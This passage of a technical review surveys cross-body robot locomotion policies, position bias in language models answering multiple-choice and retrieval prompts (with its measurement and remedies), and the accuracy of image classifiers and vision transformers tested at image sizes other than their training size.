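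Researchers working with physical robots have mostly tested changes of body, which alter the number of sensors and motors together. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) trained one walking policy on 817 simulated bodies and then ran it, without further training, on a real four-legged robot and a real humanoid, neither of which was among the 817. It worked on both, though less well on the humanoid. The policy received a description of the body derived from the robot's standard design file, so it did not have to discover which joint was which. Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, likewise report transfer to unseen real robots after training on variations of 50 designs. LocoFormer, which *PolyMorph* (2026) describes in a review of such policies, is more like the shuffled pole because it adapts to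 an unfamiliar body from a long record of its recent experience.

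## Language models and the order of answers and documents in a prompt

Word order matters in language, so designers of language models include the positional information that Tang and Ha's order-free policy leaves out. But some parts of a prompt have no meaningful order. The options in a multiple-choice question, or the documents a search system adds to a prompt, can appear in any order without changing the correct answer. The model still receives a different sequence of tokens for each order and may answer differently, which researchers call position bias.

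Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, trace position bias to the causal mask and the positional encoding. Under a causal mask, the tokens of the first option cannot attend to later options, while those of the last option can attend to all the others. The positional encoding also makes attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them. An option therefore gets a different internal representation in each position, and nothing in the architecture cancels these differences.

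### Measuring position bias

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, describe a prompt as a question $q$ and $K$ segments $s_1,\dots,s_K$, which may be answer options or documents. A template $\phi$ joins them into one text in the order $\pi$:

$$x_\pi = \phi(q, s_{\pi(1)}, \dots, s_{\pi(K)}).$$

If order did not matter, average accuracy would be about the same for every $\pi$. To test this, they put the correct segment in place $k$ for every question and measure the accuracy $e_k$. The size of the bias is the gap between the best and the worst place,

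$$\Delta = \max_k e_k - \min_k e_k .$$

They tested eight models on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The table gives $\Delta$ in percentage points for the English questions.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 |
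| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias, but the trend is uneven. When answering directly, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 had almost twice the gap of the 8-billion-parameter one. Asking the models to reason first narrowed the gap for six of the eight, while GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4. With reasoning, all eight gaps were between 1.5 and 5.1 points. The gaps could be much larger in other languages. Even with reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 3.5 points in all five languages tested.

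$\Delta$ misses some changes, because one answer that becomes wrong can offset another that becomes right. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) gives an example from a test of social bias in which one option is "unknown". Using a single fixed order misstated the overall share of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, yet the answers to 7.8% of the questions switched between "unknown" and another option when the order changed.

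In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) separate how often a model's answer changes when the options are reordered from which letters it picks on those questions. They ask each question once per rotation of its options (ABCD, DABC and so on). If the model always picks the same option, whatever its letter, its answers fall once on each letter, so only questions whose answers change ("flip") can make the letter totals uneven. Suppose A receives 28% of all answers instead of 25%. It could be that 20% of questions flip and 40% of their answers are A, since 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 40% = 28%, or that 4% of questions flip and all their answers are A, since 0.96 × 25% + 0.04 × 100% = 28%. Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, more accurate models flipped less (a rank correlation of −0.95). Flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities.

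### Labels, places and training data

In the best-known measurements of position bias, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported in 2023 that reordering the options lowered models' performance by 13% to 75%, according to *GYROval* (2026). *Off-Target Effects* gives the upper figure as 85%. They attributed the bias to a model's uncertainty between its top choices, which fits the flips that Ok and colleagues observed. Gaps this large were found in an earlier generation of models, but the causes are still in dispute.

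A model may favour the label "A" or the first position in the list. An ordinary reordering test cannot separate these preferences, because the first option always carries the letter A. A 2024 study cited in *GYROval* found that the preference for labels was stronger. Later experiments often find that position matters more. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose among as many as 160 numbered candidates and still favoured those listed early when the numbering ran backwards. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which moved the correct answer through every position in legal questions, also found that position mattered more than label.

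Removing the labels is not a good remedy. In *Hearing the Order*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried it on models that answer questions about audio recordings. Accuracy usually fell, for example from 74% to 69% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on one benchmark, and the bias did not consistently shrink. The preferred position also differed between models. Phi-4-Multimodal often favoured A, while Gemini-2.0-Flash generally favoured D.

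A third cause is training data in which an option's position predicts whether it is correct. If the correct option comes first in 40% of training questions, favouring the first option helps a model during training but causes errors afterwards. Li and colleagues suspect that worked examples in a prompt can add to this bias when their correct labels are unevenly distributed, which may help explain the 56.9-point gap in the table. *ABCD* (2026) tests this influence separately with questions made of random words, so a model can base its answer only on the labels, their positions and the pattern of earlier answers.

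Balanced training data do not solve the problem, however. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, trained a decision model on 891,107 examples in which the correct option appeared equally often in each position. A decision model takes a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in a single pass, without generating text. Other software uses such models to route requests or choose an agent's next tool. On seven benchmarks, the model's average accuracy was 67.9%, but the share of questions it answered correctly in every order tested was only 57.5%.

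### A test with identical options

The cleanest way to expose a preference for position is to make all the options identical, so that any difference in their scores must come from the positions or the labels. According to a comment in the code of Laya, an open decision model, the scores of five identical options spread by 3.59. If that is the difference between the highest and the lowest score, a softmax turns it into odds of $e^{3.59}$, or about 36 to 1. Laya divides the scores for questions of this size by 1.76 before the softmax, which reduces the odds to about 8 to 1.

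Khan and L (2026) quote this comment in *Maya a1* and report their own, larger test. They gave Laya sets of identical options and assigned the letters to places at random, so that they could measure its preferences for letters and for places separately. With 12 options, the most favoured place received 18% of the probability and the least favoured 4%, where an even split would give each 8.3%. To even out the places, 22% of the probability would have to move, compared with 12.5% for the letters. With five options, the most favoured place received only 1.4 times as much probability as the least favoured. These figures are averages, in which preferences that differ between inputs can cancel, so a single input may show a much larger spread.

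When Khan and L reordered the options in 951 ordinary questions, Laya changed its answer to 25.8% of them. Further training on 2,818 examples lowered this to 11.4%, and training on the same examples with the options shuffled lowered it to 7.2%. It is uncertain how much shuffling contributed, because repeated runs gave 8.6–13.8% without it and 7.2–9.6% with it. The model trained on shuffled options had learned to rely more on their content, but it still preferred some places when all 12 options were identical, with a ratio of 2.2 between places.

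### Evidence in the middle of a prompt

Models usually make the best use of evidence in documents at the beginning or end of a prompt and neglect evidence in the middle, a U-shaped pattern known as "lost in the middle". Yi, Ling and colleagues report in *Attention Basin* that models pay more attention to the first and last items in a list of documents or examples. MIT News reports that both architecture and training data contribute to position bias.

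Li and colleagues gave their eight models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between five positions from first to last. The total length stayed the same, so length alone could not cause the gaps between positions. In English these gaps ranged from 2.1 to 6.8 points, whereas GPT-3.5 had lost more than 20 points in an earlier experiment. Most models still showed the U-shape. With 500 questions per language, the smallest gaps amount to about ten answers, so the ranking of the better models means little.

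A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length before answering performed more evenly across positions in the prompt than the ordinary version. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which the reasoning version did better. In about two thirds of them, the ordinary version had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or to identify the most relevant one.

### Whether stronger models have lost the bias

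A small gap can mean that a model has no preference for position, or that the questions are too easy for the preference to matter. Suppose the first position adds 1 to an option's score. That bonus can change the answer when the correct option leads by 0.5, but not when it leads by 5.

*Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on every possible order of the answers to questions from five MMLU subjects. Position bias was detectable only where base accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, there were too few errors to show a pattern. Tamba argues that when frontier models show no bias on standard MMLU, the result should be treated as a failure to measure bias, not as evidence that the models are unbiased.

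Ok and colleagues support the argument by showing that the flip rate cannot exceed $K(1-A)$, where $A$ is the average accuracy over the $K$ rotations. The bound holds because every question whose answer changes produces at least one wrong answer. At 98% accuracy with four options, at most 8% of questions can flip, however strong the underlying preference.

Repeating the same prompt is a useful control because commercial models can answer identical requests differently. Ok and colleagues found that two calls to GPT-6.1 Sol disagreed on 1.6% of MMLU questions when the order differed and on 1.7% when it was the same. For the weaker GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 21.0% and 16.8%, so order had some effect. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the decision model Jev changed its choice in 1.4% of repeated comparisons but in almost 9% when the two options swapped places.

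Strong models still show a preference for some answer positions on harder tasks. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which tests models on questions about videos, the leading models no longer favoured the first option but still avoided the last. This avoidance appeared in 21 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, and measured 1.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark and 4.6 for Meta's Muse on another. Together with GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese, this suggests that the bias has become much smaller in strong models but has not vanished, and that easy English questions are a poor test for it.

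Models also seem to be more sensitive to order when the list is long. Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI's decision model kept 97.8% of its average accuracy in the worst case with four options, but only 44.2% with 151. This comparison exaggerates the effect of list length, because "worst case" means that an answer must be right in every order tested, and they tested as many orders as there were options. A model with an independent 1% chance of error in each order would be right in all 4 orders 96% of the time, but in all 151 only 22% of the time.

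### Averaging over rotations

The simplest remedy is to ask the same question with the options in several orders and average each option's scores. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, describe a question about what would be most useful at home during a power failure. The options are flashlights with batteries, hats with sunscreen, raincoats with umbrellas, and insect spray with jackets. A compressed version of Qwen3-0.6B chose whichever option was listed as A in all four rotations, so it was right only once. But when its probabilities were averaged over the four rotations, the correct answer, flashlights, scored highest, with 0.38 against 0.24 for the runner-up.

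To see why this works, suppose in a simplified example that the flashlights have a content score of 2, each other option has a content score of 1, and slot A adds 3 to the score of the option placed there.

| Order shown | Flashlights | Hats | Raincoats | Insect spray | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashlights, hats, raincoats, spray | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Flashlights |
| Hats, raincoats, spray, flashlights | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Hats |
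| Raincoats, spray, flashlights, hats | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Raincoats |
| Spray, flashlights, hats, raincoats | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Insect spray |
| Average | 2.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | Flashlights |

Each option occupies slot A once, so each receives the same average bonus of 0.75. The bonuses cancel exactly only if the bonus doesn't depend on which option is in the slot or which options are next to it. Rotations also keep the options in the same cyclic order, so hats come right after flashlights in every rotation except the one that starts with hats. With the uncompressed Qwen3-0.6B, averaging over four rotations raised accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8%. Khan and colleagues then compared this average with the average over four rotations of the reversed list. The two still gave different answers on 19% of questions, compared with 42% for single orders.

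Using every order removes the dependence on order, but the number of orders grows quickly, from 24 for four options to 3.6 million for ten. Lin and colleagues took majority votes instead of averages. On one audio benchmark, Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy rose from 43.2% to 48.6% with four rotations and to 51.5% with all 24 orders. Even rotations become impractical for long lists. On questions with 151 options, the decision model of Liu and colleagues processed 29.7 questions per second with one pass per question and 0.2 with all rotations.

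A version that needs less compute uses only two passes, one with the options in the given order and one with them reversed. Ok and colleagues found that combining the two raised accuracy by 2.8 points and stabilized about a third of the answers that had changed with option order. But the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points, so a lower flip rate is not by itself evidence of better answers.

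### Subtracting a preference for labels

The scores in the table can also be averaged by slot. Slot A averages (5 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 4.25 and each of the others averages 1.25, and the difference is the bonus of 3. A method called PriDe uses this idea. The model answers a small sample of the questions, typically 5%, in several orders, and PriDe uses the results to estimate the model's prior, which is its preference for each label regardless of content. For all other questions, PriDe divides each label's probability by its prior. Suppose the prior is 40% for A and 20% for each other letter, and the model gives A to D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on a new question. Dividing gives 1, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the answer changes from A to B.

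Once PriDe has made its estimate from a sample, it adds almost no computation, because each question needs only one pass. Ok and colleagues found that it narrowed the gap between the best and worst places from 16.7 points to 9.6 but left the flip rate unchanged. In Liu and colleagues' decision model, the correction increased the drop from average to worst-case accuracy from 10.4 points to 12.5. They had already balanced the training data, so there was probably little general preference left to remove. A single correction cannot help if the model favors the first place on one question and the last on another, and estimating it from a small sample adds errors.

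### Layouts in which options share positions

The remaining remedy changes how the model processes the prompt. In a layout called tree attention, the options are parallel branches that follow the same question. Each option's tokens can attend to the question and to earlier tokens of the same option, but not to other options. Because all the options also start at the same position number, reordering them does not change any option's internal representation. A final token attends to all the options, and its output does not change either, for the reason given earlier for Tang and Ha's layer.

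Liu and colleagues trained a model with this layout. Its average accuracy was 67.9%, the same as with the ordinary layout, and its answers no longer depended on order. Each training step took about 20% longer, but the trained model ran at a similar speed. Applying the layout to the already trained model without further training lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Processing each option separately from the question also guarantees that order doesn't affect the answers, but it lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. On questions that ask which option is *not* true, accuracy fell from 68% to 44% because the option's tokens could not attend to the question.

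Khan and L adapted Laya to a similar layout, which Laya's developers had written but not used in any published version. The flip rate fell to 0.5%, compared with 7.2% for the shuffled model, and accuracy was almost the same (86.0% against 86.3%). With 12 identical options, the preference for particular positions nearly disappeared, but a preference for particular letters remained. The layout also suits only options that make sense on their own. For example, the tokens of "all of the above" cannot attend to the options they refer to, and "above" has no meaning when every option starts at the same position.

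## Image classifiers tested at a different image size

Resizing an image changes the number of pixels but not the objects it shows. Convolutional networks with global average pooling accept images of any size, and so do transformers if they are given position encodings for the extra patches. The accuracy of both still depends on the size of the training images, and testing on images of a moderately different size can even raise it.

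Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues measured this for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019). They trained it on 224 × 224-pixel images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested the same weights at eight image sizes.

| Test size (pixels) | Accuracy (%) | Difference from 224 pixels (points) |
|---|---|---|
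| 64 | 29.4 | −47.6 |
| 128 | 65.4 | −11.6 |
| 224 | 77.0 | 0 |
| 256 | 78.0 | +1.0 |
| 288 | 78.4 | +1.4 |
| 320 | 78.3 | +1.3 |
| 384 | 77.7 | +0.7 |
| 448 | 76.6 | −0.4 |

Some loss of accuracy at small sizes is unavoidable, because a 64-pixel image contains much less detail. The gain above 224 pixels is more surprising, since the network did best at a size it was not trained on. Touvron and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers prepare training images and to the pooling layer.

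### Random crops make objects look larger

During training, a program cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels, which gives the network more varied examples. For testing, the program shrinks the whole photograph until its shorter side measures 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224 × 224 pixels.

A square photograph 1,000 pixels wide might show a dog 300 pixels tall. A training crop that covers half the photograph's area is 707 pixels wide, and shrinking it to 224 pixels wide makes the dog 95 pixels tall. In testing, the whole photograph shrinks to 256 pixels wide, so the dog is only 77 pixels tall.

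In general, let $\sigma$ be the side of the training crop as a fraction of the photograph's side, $K_{\text{train}}$ the training size, and $K_{\text{image}}$ the size of the shrunken test photograph before cropping. Training scales an object in proportion to $K_{\text{train}}/\sigma$ and testing scales it in proportion to $K_{\text{image}}$, so

$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma\,\frac{K_{\text{image}}}{K_{\text{train}}},$$

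where $r$ is the object's size in pixels. The standard program draws the crop's share of the area, $\sigma^2$, uniformly, with $\sigma$ between 0.28 and 1. The average of $\sigma$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma] = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1-0.28^3}{1-0.28^2} \approx 0.71 .$$

Since $K_{\text{image}}/K_{\text{train}}$ is about 1.15, the expected ratio is about 0.8 (Touvron and colleagues give 0.80). Objects therefore look about 20% smaller in testing than in training, and a convolutional network has no built-in way to compensate for this. Enlarging the test image by a factor of 1/0.80 = 1.25 removes the difference on average and gives 280 pixels, close to the 288 at which accuracy peaked.

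### Pooling over a different grid

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces a grid of responses for each of its 2,048 filters. The grid measures 7 × 7 for a 224-pixel image, 2 × 2 for a 64-pixel image and 14 × 14 for a 448-pixel image. The network averages each grid, so the final dense layer always receives 2,048 numbers, but their typical values depend on the size of the grid.

The network sets negative responses to zero before pooling, so an average is zero only if the filter's response is zero at every position. Suppose each response has a 74% chance of being zero, independently of the others. The average over four positions is then zero in 0.74⁴ ≈ 30% of images, and the average over 49 positions is almost never zero. Real responses at neighbouring positions are not independent, but the effect is similar. When Touvron and colleagues reduced the test images from 224 to 64 pixels,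 the share of averages equal to zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%. The share above 2 also rose, from 1.2% to 11.9%, because an average over four positions varies more than one over 49.

The final layer learned its weights on averages over 49 positions, so a change in the number of zeros among the averages or in their spread can cause errors. Larger images produce fewer zeros and less spread. Up to 288 pixels, the benefit of the corrected object size outweighs the harm from the changed averages. At 448 pixels, objects look larger than they did in training, the averages differ more from those in training, and accuracy is slightly lower than at 224 pixels.

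### Retraining only the last layers

Touvron and colleagues first tried to correct the averages with a formula that maps their distribution at the new image size back to their distribution at the old size. This helped only a little, probably because the formula treats all the filters alike.

Fine-tuning worked better. It trained only the final dense layer and the batch normalization layer just before the pooling, using the same labelled photographs as before, but at the new size and prepared as they would be for testing. This raised the network's accuracy at 384 pixels from 77.7% to 79.0%. Training the dense layer alone gave 78.9%, which is nearly all of the improvement. Training the batch normalization layer matters more when the training and test sizes are further apart.

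The repair also reduces training time, because most of the training can use small images. A network trained at 128 pixels and repaired for 224 took 124 hours on a single processor and scored 77.1%, about the same as a network trained at 224 throughout, which took 134 hours. For a test size of 384 pixels, training at 224 and then applying the repair took 152 hours and gave higher accuracy than training at 384 from the start, which took 349 hours.

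In a follow-up, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) applied the repair to EfficientNet, a more accurate family of convolutional networks. The smallest version's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 79.3%, but a much larger version, already trained on 600-pixel images, improved only from 85.2% to 85.3%. Repeated training runs differ by about 0.1 points, so the second gain could be chance. On a newer set of test photographs, the larger version's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.8% after the repair.

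### Shifts of one pixel

Much smaller alterations could also change the predictions of convolutional networks of this period. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved 200 ImageNet photographs up and down within a larger frame. For about 28% of the images, a one-pixel shift moved the correct class into or out of the network's top five predictions. Enlarging an object by a pixel could have the same effect.

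Azulay and Weiss attribute this to subsampling, in which a layer saves computation by keeping only some responses, such as every second one. Suppose a filter's only response is 8 and falls on an even position. A layer that keeps even positions passes on a total of 8, but if the image moves by one pixel, the response falls on an odd position and the total is 0. Blurring first would spread the response into 2, 4 and 2, so the even positions would total 4 in either case. Azulay and Weiss note that ResNet-50 has only one such blurring step. They also warn that blurring may lower accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, where photographers have usually centred the object.

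### Vision transformers with sixteen times as many patches

A vision transformer splits an image into square patches, usually 16 × 16 pixels, and treats each patch as a token. A 224 × 224 image has 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Many models add a class token, whose final vector goes to the classifier, making 197 tokens. An 896 × 896 image has 56 × 56 = 3,136 patches, or 3,137 tokens with the class token.

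*Spread Too Thin* (Bruce, 2026) tested eleven public ImageNet classifiers on up to sixteen times as many patches as in training. The test images were either "resized originals", which keep any extra detail in the original photograph, or "enlarged crops", which stretch the 224-pixel image and so add patches but no detail. DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, scored 79.9% at its training size. At 896 pixels it scored 41.2% on resized originals and 31.3% on enlarged crops. These drops are much larger than ResNet-50's at twice its training size, though quadrupling the size is a harsher test.

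Bruce's explanation starts from the softmax, whose weights always sum to one. Suppose that one relevant patch has a score of $g$ and each of $n$ other patches has a score of 0. The relevant patch receives a weight of

$$p = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+n}.$$

If $n = 196$ and $g = \ln 196 \approx 5.28$, then $e^g = 196$ and the weight is one half. If the number of other patches rises sixteenfold to 3,136 and the scores stay the same, the weight falls to 196/(196 + 3,136), or 5.9%.

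Measurements fit this account fairly well. In the six models with a class token and learned positions, the class token's highest patch score barely changed as the images grew. The entropy of its attention, which measures how widely the weights are spread, rose almost exactly as the logarithm of the number of patches.

### Multiplying the scores

Since the weights depend on differences between scores, making the differences larger can offset the larger crowd. If the model multiplies every score by $c$, the odds of the relevant patch against all the others change from $e^g/n$ to $e^{cg}/n$. To restore the odds from training, where there were $n_{\text{train}}$ others, $c$ must satisfy

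$$cg - \ln n = g - \ln n_{\text{train}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = 1 + \frac{\ln(n/n_{\text{train}})}{g}.$$

For a patch that received half the weight in training, $g = \ln n_{\text{train}}$, and the formula becomes $c = \ln n/\ln n_{\text{train}}$. Bruce counts all $N$ tokens instead of only the others, which makes almost no difference, and uses

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln N}{\ln N_{\text{train}}} = \frac{\ln 3137}{\ln 197} \approx \frac{8.05}{5.28} \approx 1.52 .$$

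At the training size, $\lambda$ is 1, so the correction doesn't change the model's output. It needs no training, no labels and no computation beyond that for the larger image. The table shows its effect on seven of the models at 896 pixels. Models whose names begin with "RoPE" use rotary positions.

| Model | Accuracy at 224 pixels (%) | Enlarged crops, uncorrected (%) | Enlarged crops, corrected (%) | Gain on resized originals (points) |
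|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 31.3 | 53.2 | 18.8 |
| DeiT III-B | 83.8 | 64.9 | 67.8 | 2.8 |
| AugReg ViT-S | 81.4 | 48.5 | 61.4 | 10.8 |
| AugReg2 ViT-B | 85.1 | 46.3 | 45.6 | 2.4 |
| AugReg ViT-L | 85.8 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 0.6 |
| RoPE ViT-S | 81.2 | 24.3 | 37.5 | 15.9 |
| RoPE-Mixed ViT-B | 83.8 | 49.6 | 63.2 | 11.6 |

All eleven models gained accuracy on resized originals, and ten gained on enlarged crops. The exception, AugReg2 ViT-B, lost 0.8 points at 896 pixels and 2.2 at 640. None of the models returned to its accuracy at the training size. DeiT-S lost 48.6 points on enlarged crops and regained 21.9 of them, or 45%. Across the eleven models, the median share of lost accuracy regained was 23% on enlarged crops and 33% on resized originals.

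Moderate enlargement is much less harmful. Seven of the eleven corrected models did better on resized originals with about twice as many patches (320 pixels for most models) than at their training size. Much of this improvement comes from the effect of random crops, since seven models also improved without the correction.

The formula for $c$ suggests why one multiplier doesn't suit every model. Attention already concentrated on one patch has a large $g$ and needs a smaller multiplier. Of the six models whose attention Bruce compared, AugReg2 ViT-B had the most concentrated attention at its training size, and its best multiplier at 896 pixels was 1.2. This raised its accuracy from 46.6% to 52.8% on 10,000 images not used to choose the multiplier. But the formula only gets the direction right. Applied to the measured scores, it gives multipliers between 2.1 and 2.6, while the best values for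 five models were between 1.2 and 1.7.

Developers of image generators often use the square root of $\lambda$ instead, which is about 1.23 here. In Bruce's tests, the best multiplier grew with image size about as fast as $\lambda$ on average, and roughly twice as fast as the square root, but the difference in accuracy was too small and variable to show which rule is better for these models. He recommends choosing a single multiplier by trial if a few thousand labelled images at the new size are available.

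### How much of the loss comes from dilution

The calculation above assumes that only one patch is relevant, however many others are added. In an enlarged photograph, the relevant region also covers sixteen times as many patches. If every patch were an exact copy of an old one, the region would receive the same total weight as before, just as duplicating every sensor leaves the output of the softmax version of Tang and Ha's layer unchanged. Spreading attention over more patches is therefore not harmful in itself.

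Bruce tested this by repeating every patch token sixteen times inside the model instead of enlarging the image. On a subset of the test images, DeiT-S lost 6.1 points, compared with 48.0 on real enlargements, so most of the loss on real enlargements must come from changes other than the added tokens. In an enlargement, each patch shows a smaller part of the object than any patch of the same object did in training, and the position encodings also differ.

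The copies do some harm because enlarging the image multiplies the number of patches while leaving only one class token. Suppose the exponential of the score is 49 for the class token and 1 for each patch. With 196 patches, the class token receives 49/245 = 20% of the weight, and with 3,136 it receives 1.5%. Adding $\ln 16$ to the class token's score multiplies its exponential by 16, to 784, which restores its share to 784/3,920 = 20%.

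This second correction raised the accuracy of AugReg2 ViT-B on enlarged crops by 19.6 points, although multiplying the scores had not improved it on the same images. Of the other six models, three gained between 3.2 and 16.4 points and three lost about two points. The four models that gained were those that had lost the most accuracy before the correction. With only seven models, this is weak evidence about which correction to try on another model.

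It is still unclear why multiplying the scores helps as much as it does. In small models that Bruce trained for comparison, multiplying the scores moved the class token's attention further from its pattern at the training size, yet accuracy rose by about five points. The multiplication therefore does not work simply by restoring the attention the model learned.

### Position encodings for a larger grid

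A vision transformer with learned positions has one vector for each place in its training grid, for example 14 × 14. The usual way to handle a 28 × 28 grid is interpolation, which resizes the table of vectors like an image. The vector for the top left corner stays there, and a new place between two old ones receives a weighted average of their vectors. However, the rest of the network never received these averages in training. *LookHere* (2024) points out that introducing new position vectors and modifying existing ones both create a significant distribution shift.

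Rotary positions come from a formula instead of a table, so they can be computed for a grid of any size. *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (Heo, Park and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to images and reported that accuracy held up well as test images grew. Bruce's tests of three published models of this type support that finding only for moderate changes in size. The small rotary model, which scored 81.2% at 224 pixels, scored 81.3% on resized originals at 320 and 77.7% at 448. On enlarged crops at 896 it fell to 24.3%, the lowest score of all eleven models. This large drop also shows that interpolating position tables is not the only cause of accuracy loss at larger sizes.

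Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) combine rotary positions with a learned table in *ViT-5*. Rotary positions encode offsets between patches, and they argue that a general-purpose model also needs to represent where each patch is in the frame. ViT-5 was trained only at 224 pixels and lost no noticeable accuracy between 224 and 512 pixels, while the accuracy of the older DeiT-III fell quickly as the images grew. They also changed the normalization and added learned tokens, so the improvement may not come from the positions alone. The largest test images had about five times as many patches as the training images, well below the sixteen times at which Bruce found the heaviest losses.

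### Training on many sizes

The more direct solution is to vary the size during training. *Patch n' Pack* (2023) introduced NaViT, a vision transformer trained on images between 160 and 352 pixels. NaViT replaces the table of positions with one vector for each column and one for each row, which it adds together. A 22 × 22 grid then needs 44 vectors instead of 484, and each occurs in many more training images. Across a range of test sizes, NaViT did better than a model trained at 256 pixels with interpolated positions. It also did better than a model trained on varied sizes with a full table, which had trouble with large images, probably because many of the table's positions had rarely occurred in training.

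Images of different sizes produce different numbers of tokens, which is awkward for hardware that processes equal-sized batches. NaViT solves this by packing the patches of several images into one long sequence and blocking attention between images. This avoids padding the shorter sequences with empty tokens.

Microsoft's *Mage-VL* (2026) compares an image encoder trained at a fixed size with one trained on a range of sizes. The fixed-size encoder, SigLIP2, reached its best ImageNet accuracy of about 85.9% with 256 tokens and fell to 84.7% with 676. Mage-ViT, trained on images between 224 and 448 pixels, improved steadily and passed 86.3% with 676 tokens, which correspond to a 416 × 416 pixel image, within its training range. The result shows the value of covering the range of test sizes in training, but it doesn't show how Mage-ViT would perform on sizes outside its training range.

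Training a new classifier for each size can also make a model look more robust than it would be in use. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) tested DINOv3, a large general-purpose image encoder, at sizes from 256 to 768 pixels. It fitted a separate final layer at each size, much like the repair that Touvron and colleagues applied to ResNet-50. The accuracy of the largest version tested stayed between 86.4% and 86.7%. This shows that the encoder's features remain useful at each size, but it doesn't show that one fixed classifier would work across all of them.

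Variety in training also seems to matter for recognizing parts of an image. In *What DINO saw* (2026), only models trained on objects at several scales could still distinguish an animal's head from its body when the input size changed. But training on more varied images may lower accuracy on some tasks. In *Let ViT Speak* (2026), adapting an encoder to images in their original proportions improved its results on tasks that combine images and text, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy at all three model sizes tested.

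### Native resolution in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, need large inputs for tasks such as reading documents. Shrinking a scanned invoice to 224 pixels makes its text illegible, even though that size is enough to recognize a dog in a photograph. Early models shrank every image to a fixed size. Later ones cut large images into tiles and encoded each tile separately. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a gradual shift to native resolution, in which the encoder receives the whole image at its original size and proportions. Keye-VL's developers started from an encoder with a fixed table of positions, interpolated the table to fit each image's size, and then continued training so the weights could adapt to the interpolated vectors.

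Niu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Native Visual Understanding*, compared the approaches using the same image encoder and training data for each. Their benchmark consists mainly of questions about text in 1,750 images, spread evenly over seven size ranges and five shape ranges.

| Treatment of the image | Maximum size (pixels) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to a small fixed budget | 378 × 378 | 45.4 |
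| Cut into tiles | 728 × 728 | 47.9 |
| Native resolution | 728 × 728 | 53.6 |
| Native resolution | 1,792 × 1,792 | 60.1 |

At the same maximum size, native resolution scored almost six points higher than tiles. The encoder came from Qwen2-VL, a model that already worked at native resolution, so the comparison may favour native resolution. How the image was handled made little difference on questions about its general content.

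Even models that accept images at their native size have a limit. The number of tokens grows with the area of the image, and the number of token pairs attention compares grows with the square of the number of tokens. Going from 197 tokens to 3,137 means about 250 times as many pairs. Developers therefore set a maximum number of tokens and shrink any image that exceeds it, which again discards detail.

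Models trained this way can also remain sensitive to size. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, enlarged the images in 1,000 visual questions by factors of 1.5 to 6, without adding detail. In other tests they placed the unchanged image on a larger white canvas. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct, averaged over the enlargements. The canvas results are for images placed in the centre.

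| Model | Enlarged image (%) | White margins on all sides (%) | White margins on two opposite sides (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87 | 87 | 86 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 84 | 83 | 80 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68 | 87 | 84 |
| Pixtral-12B | 89 | 71 | 52 |

Newer and larger models were not consistently more stable. Qwen3-VL-8B lost about a third of its correct answers when the only change was larger images, many more than the 2-billion-parameter version lost. Across all the models and changes tested, between 29% and 49% of wrong answers became right, though some of these were probably lucky guesses on questions with only a few possible answers.

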